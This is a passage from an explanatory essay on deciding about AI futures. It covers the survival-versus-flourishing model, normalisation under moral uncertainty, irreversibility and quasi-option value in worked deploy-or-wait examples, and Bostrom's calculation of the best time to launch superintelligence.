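The fact that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless is not a good argument for this, because almost none of them are working cars either, and General Motors still builds cars. The value of the future depends on what people are likely to make, and there is little evidence about that. In one survey, over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which is some evidence of very large differences in value. But perceived brightness and loudness grow only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus. MacAskill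 and Assadi remain agnostic, which is reasonable because humans did not evolve to be as happy as possible, and future minds might feel far more.

They also argue that Dichotomy fails even if the best uses are far better than the rest, because different groups may divide up space. If groups that make valorium control 30% of it, the future will achieve about 30% of its potential, and anyone who raises those groups' share to 31% has improved the future without preventing a catastrophe. This argument works best if there are only a few large groups. If millions of independent groups share space, their differences may average out, so that the total value is about the same whatever anyone does now. Survival would then again be the main thing left to influence.

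Uncertainty about all this seems to weaken Dichotomy further. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the longer paper, points out that averaging a two-peaked distribution with a single-peaked one leaves plenty of probability in the middle. However, if the best futures would be far better in a world where valorium exists, that world could dominate the expected value calculation even at low odds. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this reasoning has no stopping point. A view on which the best uses are 100,000 times better than the rest deserves less credence than one on which they are 1,000 times better, but hardly a hundred times less, so it would dominate. A view with a factor of ten billion would then dominate that one, and so on, so the expected value would have no finite limit.

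### Survival and flourishing

If the quality of surviving futures varies, the next question is how much improving it is worth compared with survival itself. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) answers with a model that has only two factors:

expected value of the future ≈ S × F

Surviving (S) is the probability that nothing this century causes a near-total loss of value. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if that loss doesn't happen, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future. "Best feasible" means a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things might go.

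The expected value of the future is the chance that we survive this century times the value if we do, plus the chance that we don't times the value if we don't. The second product is about zero, so it can be dropped. If we survive this century, we may still perish in a later one and miss nearly all the value. The model assumes that nobody can affect that later risk today, so the chance of surviving it multiplies the value of every option equally and doesn't change how they compare.

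In MacAskill's illustration, S is 80% and F is 10%, so the future is worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of the best feasible one. Eliminating the entire 20% existential risk this century would raise this to 1 × 0.1 = 10%. Leaving that risk unchanged and raising F from 10% to 12.5%, a modest improvement in surviving futures, would also give 0.8 × 0.125 = 10%.

If someone could solve either problem completely, the gap would be much wider. Perfect safety would add 2 percentage points and perfect flourishing 72, or 36 times as much. The ratio is very sensitive to the inputs:

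| Surviving (S) | Flourishing (F) | Gain from perfect flourishing ÷ gain from perfect safety |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 |

Most of the argument therefore depends on the claim that F is low. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest modelling a future's value as the product of many factors, such as how it treats digital minds, how many people it contains and who gets the resources of space. A civilisation that scores 80% on each of five factors then achieves only 33% of the possible value, and one that is perfect on four and scores 10% on the fifth achieves 10%. They add that a serious moral flaw may be hard to notice from within, as slavery was for many societies that practised it. The estimates of F are far from firm. MacAskill once put it below 1%, then raised it to nearly 10%, and now gives a range of 5–10%.

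The model also treats S and F as independent, and they probably aren't. Forethought asks what we learn when someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with F at 1% and a 38% risk. On average F is 10% and the risk is 20%, as before. But a catastrophe is nineteen times as likely in the badly run world, so if someone has had to prevent one, there is a 95% chance that we live in that world. The expected value of F then drops from 10% to 1.9%, and preventing the catastrophe is worth about a fifth of what it would be if S and F were independent.

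These ratios don't measure what a year's work would achieve. With S at 80% and F at 10%, a team that cuts existential risk by one percentage point does as much good as one that raises F by an eighth of a point, but a team that can do the latter may be much harder to find. Forethought itself thinks its case is weakest here. One company can pay for alignment research, and one foundation can stockpile masks, but rules about AI rights or the ownership of space need governments to agree. Some of those rules would go against the interests of people now alive. New fields of research also take years to produce results, and superintelligence could arrive first.

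### Whether a bad lock-in is already a catastrophe

A defender of Maxipok can accept much of this and deny that it counts against the rule. An existential catastrophe includes any permanent and drastic loss of potential, even if nobody dies. If badly mistaken people took permanent control of the world and wasted most of its potential, preventing that would already be part of reducing existential risk.

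MacAskill and Assadi count a permanent totalitarian regime as an existential catastrophe, along with a misaligned AI that wastes the future but keeps some humans alive. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves surveys four broad ways of defining the term and finds that extinction alone doesn't cover all the cases of interest.

Many losses are permanent without being drastic. The world government reduces the future's value by 5%, and a division of space that gives half of it to people with poor values reduces it by perhaps 50%. Widening the definition of catastrophe to include such cases would make the problem worse, because Maxipok treats all catastrophes alike, so a 5% loss would count as much as extinction.

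Where the line between survival and catastrophe falls can even determine which problem looks bigger. Forethought draws it very low, counting a future as survival unless its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. If one in ten of the futures above this line is worth 91% of the best future and the rest are worth 1% each, F is 10%. With S at 80%, perfect flourishing is again worth 36 times as much as perfect safety. If the line is raised so that the futures worth 1% count as catastrophes, S falls to 8% and F rises to 91%. Perfect safety is then worth over a hundred times as much as perfect flourishing, although the probability and value of each future are unchanged.

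The dispute is therefore partly about words, but it also depends on how much of the future's value lock-ins would remove. If most possible lock-ins would remove over 90%, then avoiding catastrophe in the wide sense is a good guide, even though some futures fall in between. If they usually remove 5% or 30%, the rule will miss much of what matters. The rule also has a practical advantage, because rival governments can agree not to destroy the world far more easily than they can agree on how to shape its future.

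### When moral theories disagree

All these calculations depend on a settled view of what makes a future good. A planner without one may divide her confidence among several moral theories. One theory might count only people alive today, which could favour deploying superintelligence sooner. Another might count a trillion future lives as a trillion times as important as one.

The obvious method is to take an expected value over theories instead of futures:

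EC(A) = c₁w₁(A) + c₂w₂(A) + … + cₙwₙ(A)

Here c₁ is her credence in the first theory (the probability she gives to its being right), w₁(A) is how choiceworthy action A would be if that theory were right, and so on for all n theories. The sum is the action's expected choiceworthiness. But the theories have no common unit. Each theory's unit is as arbitrary as the payoffs' unit, yet multiplying all of a theory's numbers by a thousand gives that theory a thousand times as much influence on the sum.

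Moorhouse and MacAskill give an example in which a planner has one-third credence in each of three theories. In all three, extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. In the first theory, value has no upper or lower limit, so a happy civilisation confined to our solar system is worth only 0.0001, and the worst feasible future is worth −1. In the second, value has both limits, the happy solar system is worth 0.8, and the worst future is worth −1. In the third, value has an upper limit but no lower one, and the values are the same as in the second except that the worst future is worth −10,000.

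The planner has two options. The cautious one gives a 5% chance of the best future, a 90% chance of the happy solar system and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious one gives a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia, which we can take to be the worst feasible future. The options then have these expected values:

| Theory | Cautious option | Ambitious option | Gap between best and worst futures |
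|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 0.05 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Upper and lower limits | 0.77 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Upper limit only | 0.77 | −999.3 | 10,001 |

Averaging the unadjusted numbers gives 0.53 for the cautious option and about −333 for the ambitious one, and almost all of this difference comes from the third theory.

Range normalisation rescales each theory's values so that the gap between its best and worst futures is the same for every theory. Dividing each row by its gap and averaging again gives about 0.14 for the cautious option and 0.17 for the ambitious one. The ambitious option now ranks higher, although the planner's credences and each theory's ranking of the options are unchanged.

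A third scale is based on judgements that two theories seem to share. Twice as much suffering is twice as bad under both the theory with no limits and the one with only an upper limit, so perhaps the worst future is equally bad under both. The planner therefore multiplies the first row by 10,000 to make the two values for that future match. The averages become about 168 for the cautious option and 1,667 for the ambitious one, which now wins by a factor of about ten.

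It is hard to show that any one of these scales is correct. Moorhouse and MacAskill object to scales fixed by the best or worst feasible future because these depend on the size of the reachable universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that it was over a billion times larger than they had thought. On such a scale, this discovery would have cut the influence of a theory that sets no limit on value to less than a billionth of what it was in any choice whose effects had a fixed size, which seems absurd.

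They find variance normalisation more plausible. It rescales each theory's values so that every theory has the same variance across a fixed set of possible outcomes. Suppose there are a hundred equally likely futures. A strict theory gives a value of 1 to one future and 0 to the rest, while a lenient theory gives 1 to fifty futures and 0 to the rest. Both have a range of 1, but their standard deviations (the square roots of their variances) are about 0.1 and 0.5. Now suppose a policy raises the chance of the one future the strict theory values from 1% to 11%, but lowers the chance of getting a future the lenient theory values from 50% to 20%. If the theories are normalised by range, a planner with equal credence in both should reject the policy, because the gain of 0.1 is smaller than the loss of 0.3. If they are normalised by standard deviation, the gain is about 1 and the loss is 0.6, so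 she should accept it.

In Moorhouse and MacAskill's comparison, variance normalisation puts the cautious option only slightly ahead. The only strong conclusion they draw from it is that the choice of scale matters a great deal, and a planner who reports results on only one scale hides much of her uncertainty.

A moral parliament avoids the need for a common unit. The planner imagines an assembly in which each theory has delegates in proportion to her credence in it, and asks what they would agree on after bargaining. Each delegate only has to compare options by the standards of one theory. Suppose sixty delegates care mainly about preventing extinction and forty mainly about the welfare of AI systems. Under majority voting, the sixty would win every vote and could ignore the rest. If a lottery weighted by seats settled each vote instead, the sixty would have a 40% chance of losing and so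 a reason to bargain. They might accept protections for AI systems in return for a slower release schedule, a deal both sides prefer to the lottery.

The parliament's delegates are imaginary, so the planner has to guess how they would bargain. The outcome may also depend on the voting rule and on which issues come up together, so adding an item to the agenda could change a theory's influence. The parliament seems most useful when looking for compromises that an average would miss, and least useful when there is only one indivisible choice and nothing to trade.

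### Futures that cannot be ranked

Even a single moral theory may not rank every future. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that a reasonable view could treat some pairs of outcomes as incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. Other views reject the idea of impartially good outcomes, which would leave the cells of the developer's table empty.

A simple test distinguishes incomparable futures from equal ones. Suppose that neither a small, free human civilisation nor a vast civilisation of contented digital minds seems better than the other. If the two were exactly equal, adding one more thriving city to the human civilisation would make it the better future. If the improved human future still seems neither better nor worse than the digital one, the original two were not equal. Some philosophers say that such options are "on a par". Others reply that we don't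 know which is better, and that more careful thought would tell us. The test can't settle that dispute, because we would give the same answers if we just didn't know which future was better.

The table is still useful when some futures are only partly comparable. Suppose that when safety is easy, the slower future under staging can't be compared precisely with the faster one under full speed, and that any payoff from 75 to 90 would be defensible in place of 80. With the original probabilities, the expected value of staging then ranges from 58.5 to 66. Full speed, at 62, falls within that range, so neither action is better than the other. The moratorium, at 43.5, is worse than both across the whole range and can be ruled out.

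Either remaining choice seems permissible, but a series of permissible choices can leave someone worse off. Someone who regards the human and digital futures as on a par might trade the human future with an extra city for the digital one, and later trade the digital one for the human future without the extra city. Neither exchange is for something worse, but she ends up with less than she started with. To avoid this, she has to remember what she has already turned down, which is hard for governments that change every few years.

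## Irreversibility and the value of waiting to learn

A government that cannot tell which of two futures is better can at least avoid ruling one out by accident. An irreversible decision makes some futures impossible or prohibitively difficult to reach. Strictly speaking, every decision does this because lost time cannot be recovered, so the important questions are which futures a decision removes and how good they might have been.

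Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, represents irreversibility by the choices that today's decision leaves open for tomorrow. In his simplest case, someone who picks option 0 today can pick either 0 or 1 tomorrow, while someone who picks 1 must stay with 1. In a milder case, a planner can pave as much farmland as she likes in each period but can never turn a highway back into a field. Each road she builds reduces the farmland she can have later but still leaves her some choice.

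### Physical, economic and political irreversibility

Some changes are impossible to reverse for natural or technical reasons, as when a species dies out. Publishing model weights is close to this, since the developer can never again be the only one who has them. The loss may shrink with time, though. If two years later anyone can cheaply train an equally capable model, the release no longer rules out any future that would otherwise be possible.

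Other decisions are reversible, but reversing them costs too much. The OECD gives the example of "dedicated" investments such as fishing fleets, which their owners cannot easily convert to another use. Dyson and Oliveira (2007), in *Flexibility, Robustness and Real Options*, describe a spectrum from investments a firm can reverse for free to those it cannot reverse at all, with assets it can resell only at a loss in between.

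Companies that rebuild their work around an AI system are somewhere on that spectrum. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that pays a cost it can't recover to install a system, and captures only a share ρ of later progress in AI because upgrading would mean rebuilding much of what it has installed. Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, finds that faster progress can be a reason to wait. Leaving aside what the company learns from using the system, extra expected progress favours waiting whenever the probability that it would adopt later exceeds ρ. With a 60% chance of adopting later and ρ at 30%, each unit of extra progress adds twice as much to the value of waiting as to that of installing now.

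A decision can be politically irreversible even if reversing it would be cheap and physically easy, because the people with the power to reverse it refuse. A parliament that had given AI systems the right to own property could repeal the law in an afternoon, but by then the systems and everyone who traded with them would have something to lose and money to spend on opposing repeal. Denying AI systems rights can become just as hard to reverse, because an industry that relied on their unpaid labour would fight to keep it.

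A reversible decision can also become irreversible. A claim on a distant star system might begin as an entry in a register, which governments could cancel by treaty. Once settlers have arrived and fortified the place, cancelling the claim would mean a war, which the attackers could not win if defence is as easy as MacAskill supposes.

These differences affect what a cautious planner can do. She can write a law on AI rights that expires after ten years, so its supporters have to win a second vote to renew it. A company can pay more for a system with replaceable parts, which raises ρ. No comparable remedy exists for published weights, so developers have to take any precautions before releasing them.

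### Counting the plans that remain

In 1972 the operational researchers Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta proposed a simple measure of how much a first decision leaves open. The planner lists every long-run plan that she would find acceptable and counts how many of them she could still carry out after the decision. Rosenhead (2013), in *Robustness Analysis*, defines the score of an initial decision d as

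score of d = acceptable plans still attainable after d / all acceptable plans

Rosenhead calls this score "robustness". It measures flexibility, so it is narrower than the idea of a robust action, which does acceptably well across many futures.

In an example from Dyson and Oliveira, a firm can launch a new product, enter a new market or buy another company. In one scenario, six of the possible end states are desirable. Launching the product leaves two of them within reach, a score of 2/6, while entering the market leaves five, a score of 5/6. Entering the market scores much higher, but the one desirable end state it rules out might be far more desirable than the other five.

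Mogensen and Thorstad (2020), in *Tough enough?*, explain why the score can mislead in this way. The score's inventors noted that it ranks decisions just as the Laplace rule would if every acceptable plan were worth 1 and every other plan 0. The Laplace rule treats all possibilities as equally likely and picks the action with the best average. The score therefore ignores how likely each plan is to succeed, how good it would be, and how bad the unacceptable outcomes are. A decision that keeps five good plans open gets 5/6 whether the alternative to those plans is a small disappointment or human extinction.

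The score also depends on how finely the planner divides her list. Suppose a government would accept four long-run arrangements for a powerful model, one where anyone may have the weights and three where a public body controls them. Publishing the weights scores 1/4, and placing them permanently in public custody scores 3/4. If an official then splits the open arrangement into five versions with different licences, publishing scores 5/8 and custody 3/8, though neither decision has changed. The scores therefore seem best used to start a discussion. According to Dyson and Oliveira, Rosenhead intended them for this and did not want anyone to follow them slavishly.

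### What Arrow, Fisher and Henry added

Counting plans also leaves out one of the main reasons for keeping them open, which is that the planner may know more when she has to choose. The economist Burton Weisbrod introduced the term "option value" in 1964 for the extra value of keeping something available when future supply or demand is uncertain. As *Quasi-Option Value* (1993) explains, later research traced that value to people's dislike of risk. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher described a value that comes from learning and exists even for someone who doesn't mind risk. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Quasi-option value, as this is now known, is what expected learning adds to the value of waiting.

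Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, set out the model for a tract of wild land. A planner may develop it now or later, and development is irreversible. She knows the benefits of developing or preserving it in the first period, but not those in the second. Let D be the second-period benefit if somebody has developed the land by then, and P the benefit if nobody has. If she will learn D and P before the second period starts, a planner who waits gets whichever is larger. If she will learn nothing, she has to settle for whichever is larger on average. The difference is

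quasi-option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

where E stands for expected value. It can't be negative, because somebody who sees the answer before choosing can always ignore it and do what she would have done anyway.

Fisher and Hanemann's partly hypothetical example concerns a wild relative of maize from a remote mountain region of Mexico. The plant grows back every year without resowing, a trait breeders might be able to give to ordinary maize. Fisher and Hanemann assume a 25% chance that preserving the land brings any future benefit and a 90% chance that developing it does. The expected future benefits are $0.763 billion with preservation and $3.111 billion with development. Even so, the chance to see the breeders' results before deciding is worth $0.328 billion. The planner should therefore develop the land at once only if this brings over $0.328 billion more in immediate benefits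 than preserving it. If she ignored the prospect of learning, she would develop it for any immediate gain.

The model assumes that she learns the same amount whether or not she develops the land. That is reasonable for maize, since botanists learn by studying the plant and developing the land would teach them little. The assumption is less reasonable for AI systems because some of their faults may show up only in use.

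### Deploy now or wait for a test

Consider a developer with a finished system that is safe with probability 0.7 and unsafe with probability 0.3. Deploying it is worth +100 if it is safe and −150 if it is not, and the developer cannot take it back. Abandoning it is worth 0. Waiting for one round of tests costs 10, mainly in benefits that people go without in the meantime. (These numbers are invented too, and are on a different scale from the earlier table.)

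If the developer deploys now, the expected value is 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25. If it waits for a perfect test, it will deploy only a safe system, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 60. If it waits and learns nothing, it will deploy later at the same odds, which is worth 25 − 10 = 15. The quasi-option value is 60 − 15 = 45, which equals the expected loss that the test prevents, 0.3 × 150. Since the developer would deploy later anyway if it learned nothing, it only has to compare this 45 with the 10 it loses by waiting.

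Real tests make mistakes. Suppose that 90% of safe systems pass, and so do 40% of unsafe ones. Waiting is then worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 100 − 0.3 × 0.4 × 150 − 10 = 35, which is still better than deploying now. If 80% of unsafe systems pass, waiting is worth only 17, so deploying now is better. A pass on this weaker test raises the probability that the system is safe from 70% to only 72%. If 90% of safe systems pass, waiting is worthwhile only when fewer than about 62% of unsafe systems pass.

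| What the developer learns by waiting | Value of waiting | Quasi-option value | Dixit–Pindyck option value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test | 60 | 45 | 35 |
| 90% of safe and 40% of unsafe systems pass | 35 | 20 | 10 |
| 90% of safe and 80% of unsafe systems pass | 17 | 2 | 0 |
| Nothing | 15 | 0 | 0 |

The last column uses a different definition of option value, which the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck gave in 1994 in their work on business investment. It is the value of the developer's best choice when it can act now or later, using whatever it learns in between, minus the value of its best choice when it must act now or never. With a perfect test this is 60 − 25 = 35. With the weaker test it is zero, because the developer would not wait even if it could.

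Economists have sometimes treated the two values as the same thing. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows how they differ and how to use each one correctly. If the Dixit–Pindyck value is positive, the developer should wait. If it is zero, the developer should deploy when the expected value of doing so is positive and abandon the system when it is negative. Quasi-option value leaves out part of the value of waiting, because a developer that waits can still deploy later even if it learns nothing. Traeger calls the value of that possibility the simple option value. In the second row of the table, the quasi-option value is 20 and the simple option value is 15, so waiting is worth 35, compared with 25 for deploying now. Comparing the quasi-option value alone with 25 would wrongly favour deploying.

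Quasi-option value also overstates what a test is worth to a developer that has not yet decided to wait. Fisher and Hanemann point out that it is the value of information conditional on the planner having kept her options open. A developer that has to wait anyway, perhaps because a regulator requires it, should pay up to 45 for a perfect test. But one that is free to deploy today should pay at most 35, because it could have had 25 without the test.

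If the stakes rise to +160 for a safe system and −290 for an unsafe one, deploying now is still worth 0.7 × 160 − 0.3 × 290 = 25, but waiting for a perfect test is worth 102 instead of 60. The expected value of deploying now is therefore not enough to determine the value of waiting.

The other change is to let the developer withdraw an unsafe system after deployment. If it does so before any harm occurs in a fraction r of cases, deploying now is worth 25 + 45r, which exceeds the 60 from waiting for a perfect test once r passes about 78%. A company that runs a model on its own computers might hope to reach that rate if the harms are gradual and easy to notice, but r is essentially zero for a model whose weights have been published.

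### When waiting closes options too

So far, the only harm from waiting has been a loss of 10. Critics of waiting can reply that failing to act also closes options. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) cites the economist Charles Kolstad's point that a society that invests in pollution control and then learns that the damage is low cannot instantly get rid of the equipment. The OECD similarly notes that both the benefits and the costs of a policy may be irreversible. In the case of AI, the deaths of patients while a useful medical system awaits testing cannot be reversed, and the body that enforces a moratorium may be hard to dissolve.

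A rival makes the objection much stronger. Suppose that if the developer waits, there is a probability h that a careless competitor releases a dangerous system of its own and causes the −150 outcome. Suppose also that deploying now would prevent this. Waiting for a perfect test is then worth

(1 − h) × 70 − h × 150 − 10 = 60 − 220h

This is more than 25 only if h is below 35/220, or about 16%. With the test that 40% of unsafe systems pass, h has to be below about 5%. A developer could therefore be right to deploy at once even when a good test is available, the possible loss is large and the decision is irreversible.

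Only the risk that waiting adds should be compared with that 16%, not the whole risk from the rival. Suppose the rival has a 10% chance of causing the catastrophe even if the developer deploys now, and a 20% chance if it waits. Deploying now is then worth 0.9 × 25 − 0.1 × 150 = 7.5, and waiting for a perfect test is worth 60 − 44 = 16. Waiting is better even though h is 20%, because half of that risk would remain if the developer deployed now. The developer has to estimate how much risk its own delay adds, and it has a commercial interest in a high estimate. A fuller timing model would also let the risk grow with the length of the delay.

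Starting a business and closing one both use up an option, and businesses seem to take this seriously. Dyson and Oliveira report Dixit's observation that firms tend to invest only when the return is three to four times their cost of capital, yet keep operating at a loss for a long time. An AI developer can likewise lose options by acting or by not acting, so irreversibility gives it no general reason to prefer inaction. It has to ask what each choice would prevent it from doing later, and how much that would matter to it.

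### Why more learning need not favour caution

Epstein's paper shows that if safety research is going to advance quickly, being more cautious now and waiting for the results is right for some decisions and wrong for others.

It is right when the choice is all or nothing and only one option is irreversible. Committing today has the same expected value however much anyone learns later, because the information comes too late to act on. More information can only raise the expected value of waiting or leave it unchanged. So if waiting is the best choice with a poor test, it is also the best choice with a more informative one. The deploy-or-wait example has this form when h is zero. When h is positive, a better test still can't make waiting less attractive if the test takes no longer and does not change the risk from the rival.

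In the example of farms and highways, the planner likewise paves less land now if she expects to learn more. A manufacturer that can order machines early at a low price or late at a higher one also orders fewer early the more it expects to learn in between.

With saving, expecting better information can be a reason either to keep options open or to give some up. Epstein imagines a person who spends her wealth over three periods and learns in the second how well her remaining investments are likely to do. Money she spends in the first period is gone, so saving keeps her options open. If she expects more informative news, she has a reason to save more, since she can invest the savings more wisely. But she also has a reason to save less, because better information will make her later self better off with any given sum, so she can worry less about the future and spend more now.

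Which reason is stronger depends on her relative risk aversion, the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when she becomes 1% richer. Expecting to learn more makes her save more if this number is below 1 and less if it is above 1. At exactly 1, the two effects cancel. Epstein finds that a firm that has to order machines before it hires workers may likewise order more or fewer when it expects better information about prices, depending on its technology.

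Gollier and colleagues apply this reasoning to a product that may turn out to be toxic, such as asbestos or carbon dioxide, where the damage depends on total use over time. Because scientists will learn more about the damage later, society could use the product freely now and cut back if the news is bad, but it would then have to cut back sharply after years of accumulated exposure, which is a reason to restrict use early. They find that scientific progress justifies earlier restrictions only if people's prudence is more than twice their absolute risk aversion. Prudence measures how much people increase their savings when their future becomes riskier, and absolute risk aversion measures how much they dislike a risk of a given size. For people with constant relative risk aversion, the condition is met only when their relative risk aversion is below 1, as in Epstein's savings example.

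A government would face a similar problem if heavy use of AI eroded the skills of doctors or engineers year by year. It would have to choose how much use to allow, not just whether to allow it. Even if researchers were about to find out how serious the damage was, that alone would not determine whether the government should allow more or less use in the meantime. It could allow more and rely on their warning, or allow less so that more skilled people would still be at work if the damage proved serious.

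Economists disagree about how often the ambiguity matters. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* cautions that some conclusions about option value change when a planner can choose among many levels of development. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that expected learning favours flexibility more widely than most economists recognise. It finds that this effect fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods, but holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases. That last condition seems plausible for a release decision, because a warning is worth more to a developer that can still stop.

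### When waiting is a real option

Business researchers use the term "real option" for the ability to make, change or abandon an actual investment later, by analogy with a financial option to buy shares at a fixed price. Tewari cites a warning by Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal that a sequence of decisions is a real option only if there is a credible right to act later, the possible loss from holding the option is limited, and the later choice is meaningful. A developer that waits for test results could fail to meet any of these conditions, in which case its delay would not be a real option.

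A developer that waits may lose the option to deploy. A customer might sign with somebody else, or a new law might ban the system whether or not it is safe. If there is a probability b that the developer can no longer deploy after the test, and no rival threatens to cause a catastrophe, waiting for a perfect test is worth (1 − b) × 70 − 10, which is less than the 25 from deploying now once b exceeds 50%. The option not to deploy matters just as much, and the developer loses it if someone steals and publishes the weights during the tests.

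Keeping the option open must not cost too much either. If the perfect test takes five rounds instead of one, and each round costs 10, waiting is worth only 20. Tewari's model includes a cheaper way to learn, a small pilot that the company can abandon. The pilot is better than simply waiting exactly when the capability the company builds is worth more than the pilot costs. The model assumes that the company can lose no more than the cost of the pilot. That is fair for most office software, but a pilot of a powerful AI system could cause the harm it was meant to detect.

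Suppose the test, which 40% of unsafe systems pass, is a trial with real users, and an unsafe system has probability c of causing the full loss of 150 during the trial. The trial is then worth 35 − 27c. This is better than deploying the system to everyone at once as long as c is below about 37%, so even a rather dangerous trial can be better than none. The same test in a sealed laboratory would be worth the full 35. Tewari's model also leaves out competition, so it can't show whether a rival would take advantage of the delay caused by a trial.

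Finally, the developer must be willing to act on what it learns. A company that has spent billions on a system may find reasons to release it even after a bad result. With the 40% test, deploying despite a failure lowers the expected value of waiting by 20, so if the company would do this with probability q, waiting is worth 35 − 20q. If q is above one half, waiting is worth less than deploying now, because the added protection no longer makes up for the delay. An outside body with the power to block the release could lower q, though whether it would use that power is a political question.

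Learning also changes the earlier comparison, in which full speed had an expected value of 62 and tested stages had 61. If a developer advancing in stages could speed up once it found that safety is easy, and this raised its payoff in that case from 80 to 90, the expected value of staging would rise to 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 30 = 66, four points more than full speed.

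## When to deploy superintelligence

The deploy-or-wait examples used an invented figure for the cost of a round of tests. Several authors have tried to calculate how much would be lost by delaying a superintelligent system, and how much extra safety would justify the delay. Their answers range from launching immediately to waiting for most of a century, largely because they disagree about whose losses count.

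Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes a person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who are already alive. An impersonal view would also give weight to everyone who might be born later. Delay is bad for people now alive because disease, ageing and other misfortunes kill about 170,000 of them every day, and superintelligence might prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who could die in surgery but will die of the disease fairly soon without it.

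### The go/no-go calculation

His simplest model allows only two choices, to launch superintelligence now or never. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If it goes well, he assumes that medicine brings everyone's death rate down to that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, roughly 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1/0.0007, or about 1,400, years on average. Let x be the probability that the launch kills everybody immediately. Launching raises life expectancy if

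(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true whenever x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

The threshold remains high under more modest assumptions. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If life after the launch were also twice as good as life now, it would be 67%.

Bostrom says his model shows only when launching superintelligence would increase life expectancy, and that it ignores much else that matters. He was replying to critics who had wrongly taken him to call a 97% risk of extinction acceptable. He also writes in the paper that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. A developer can also wait while researchers make the system safer, so the choice is not limited to launching now or never.

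### Waiting for safer systems

To find the best delay, Bostrom gives people a yearly death rate of m₀ = 1/40 before a launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one. The risk that the launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls by the same percentage every year, so that after t years it is p(t) = p₀e^(−rt). (If the risk falls by 5% a year, r is −ln 0.95, or about 0.051.) Life expectancy with a launch at time t is then

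E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p(t))/m₁

The first term is the time an average person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, multiplied by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

If the risk is already below p*, the best delay is zero. Otherwise it is ln(p₀/p*)/r years.

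Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by 5% of its value each year. Then the best delay is 8.8 years, when the risk reaches p*, which is 32%. This gives a life expectancy of 774 years, compared with 700 for launching immediately. Waiting until the risk was 1% would take 76 years and reduce life expectancy to 240 years, because about 85% of the people now alive would have died before the launch.

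The table applies the formula to other cases. It shows the best delay in years.

| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | 5% a year | 20% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 8.8 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 14.3 | 18.0 | 9.4 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 31.4 | 21.3 | 10.2 | 4.8 | 2.0 |

Very slow and very fast progress in reducing the risk both favour an early launch. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, the first year of waiting removes only half a percentage point of risk, while 2.5% of the population dies. If the risk falls by 90% a year, nearly all of it is gone within two years, and waiting longer gains little. For a 50% starting risk, the best delay is longest, at about 9.6 years, when the risk falls by 7 or 8% a year. Progress is then fast enough for the reduction in risk to outweigh each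 year's deaths, but too slow to remove most of the risk quickly. The higher the starting risk, the slower the progress at which the delay peaks. If the risk is above 97% and never falls, the best choice is never to launch.

### Discounting, better lives and risk aversion

So far a year of life in the year 3000 has counted as much as a year of life now. Many people care less about the distant future, and Bostrom represents this with a yearly discount rate ρ. At 3%, the 1,400 years after a successful launch count as only about 33, while the 40 years people can expect without one count as 18. People have less to gain from the gamble, so they should wait for better odds. The launch threshold becomes

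p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + ρ + r)

and in the example with a 50% risk falling by 5% a year, the best delay rises from 8.8 to 15.3 years. Bostrom describes the effect as turning some immediate launches into short waits, but it can be larger than that. If the same risk falls by only 1% a year, discounting changes the best delay from zero to 29 years.

If life after the launch is twice as good as life before it, the 15.3-year wait drops to 5.7 years and the 29-year wait drops to zero. Further improvements make less and less difference. No matter how good life after the launch would be, someone who discounts at 3% should not launch immediately if the risk is above 52% and falling by 5% a year, because the better odds of reaching that life outweigh the loss from a short delay.

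Bostrom then allows for risk aversion. Few people would toss a coin to decide whether their remaining life should double or end immediately, which suggests that an extra decade matters less to someone who already expects to live for centuries. He gives x years of discounted, quality-adjusted life the value x^(1−γ)/(1−γ), and takes γ = 0.26 from studies in health economics. Doubling a life then makes it only 1.67 times as valuable, so the coin toss is a bad bet. In the running example, the best delay rises from 5.7 years to about 9.

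These adjustments move the launch date by up to a decade, but the risk at launch stays between 23% and 37%. An existing person who maximises expected life in this way would therefore accept roughly a one-in-three chance that everyone dies.

### Reaching the capability, then pausing

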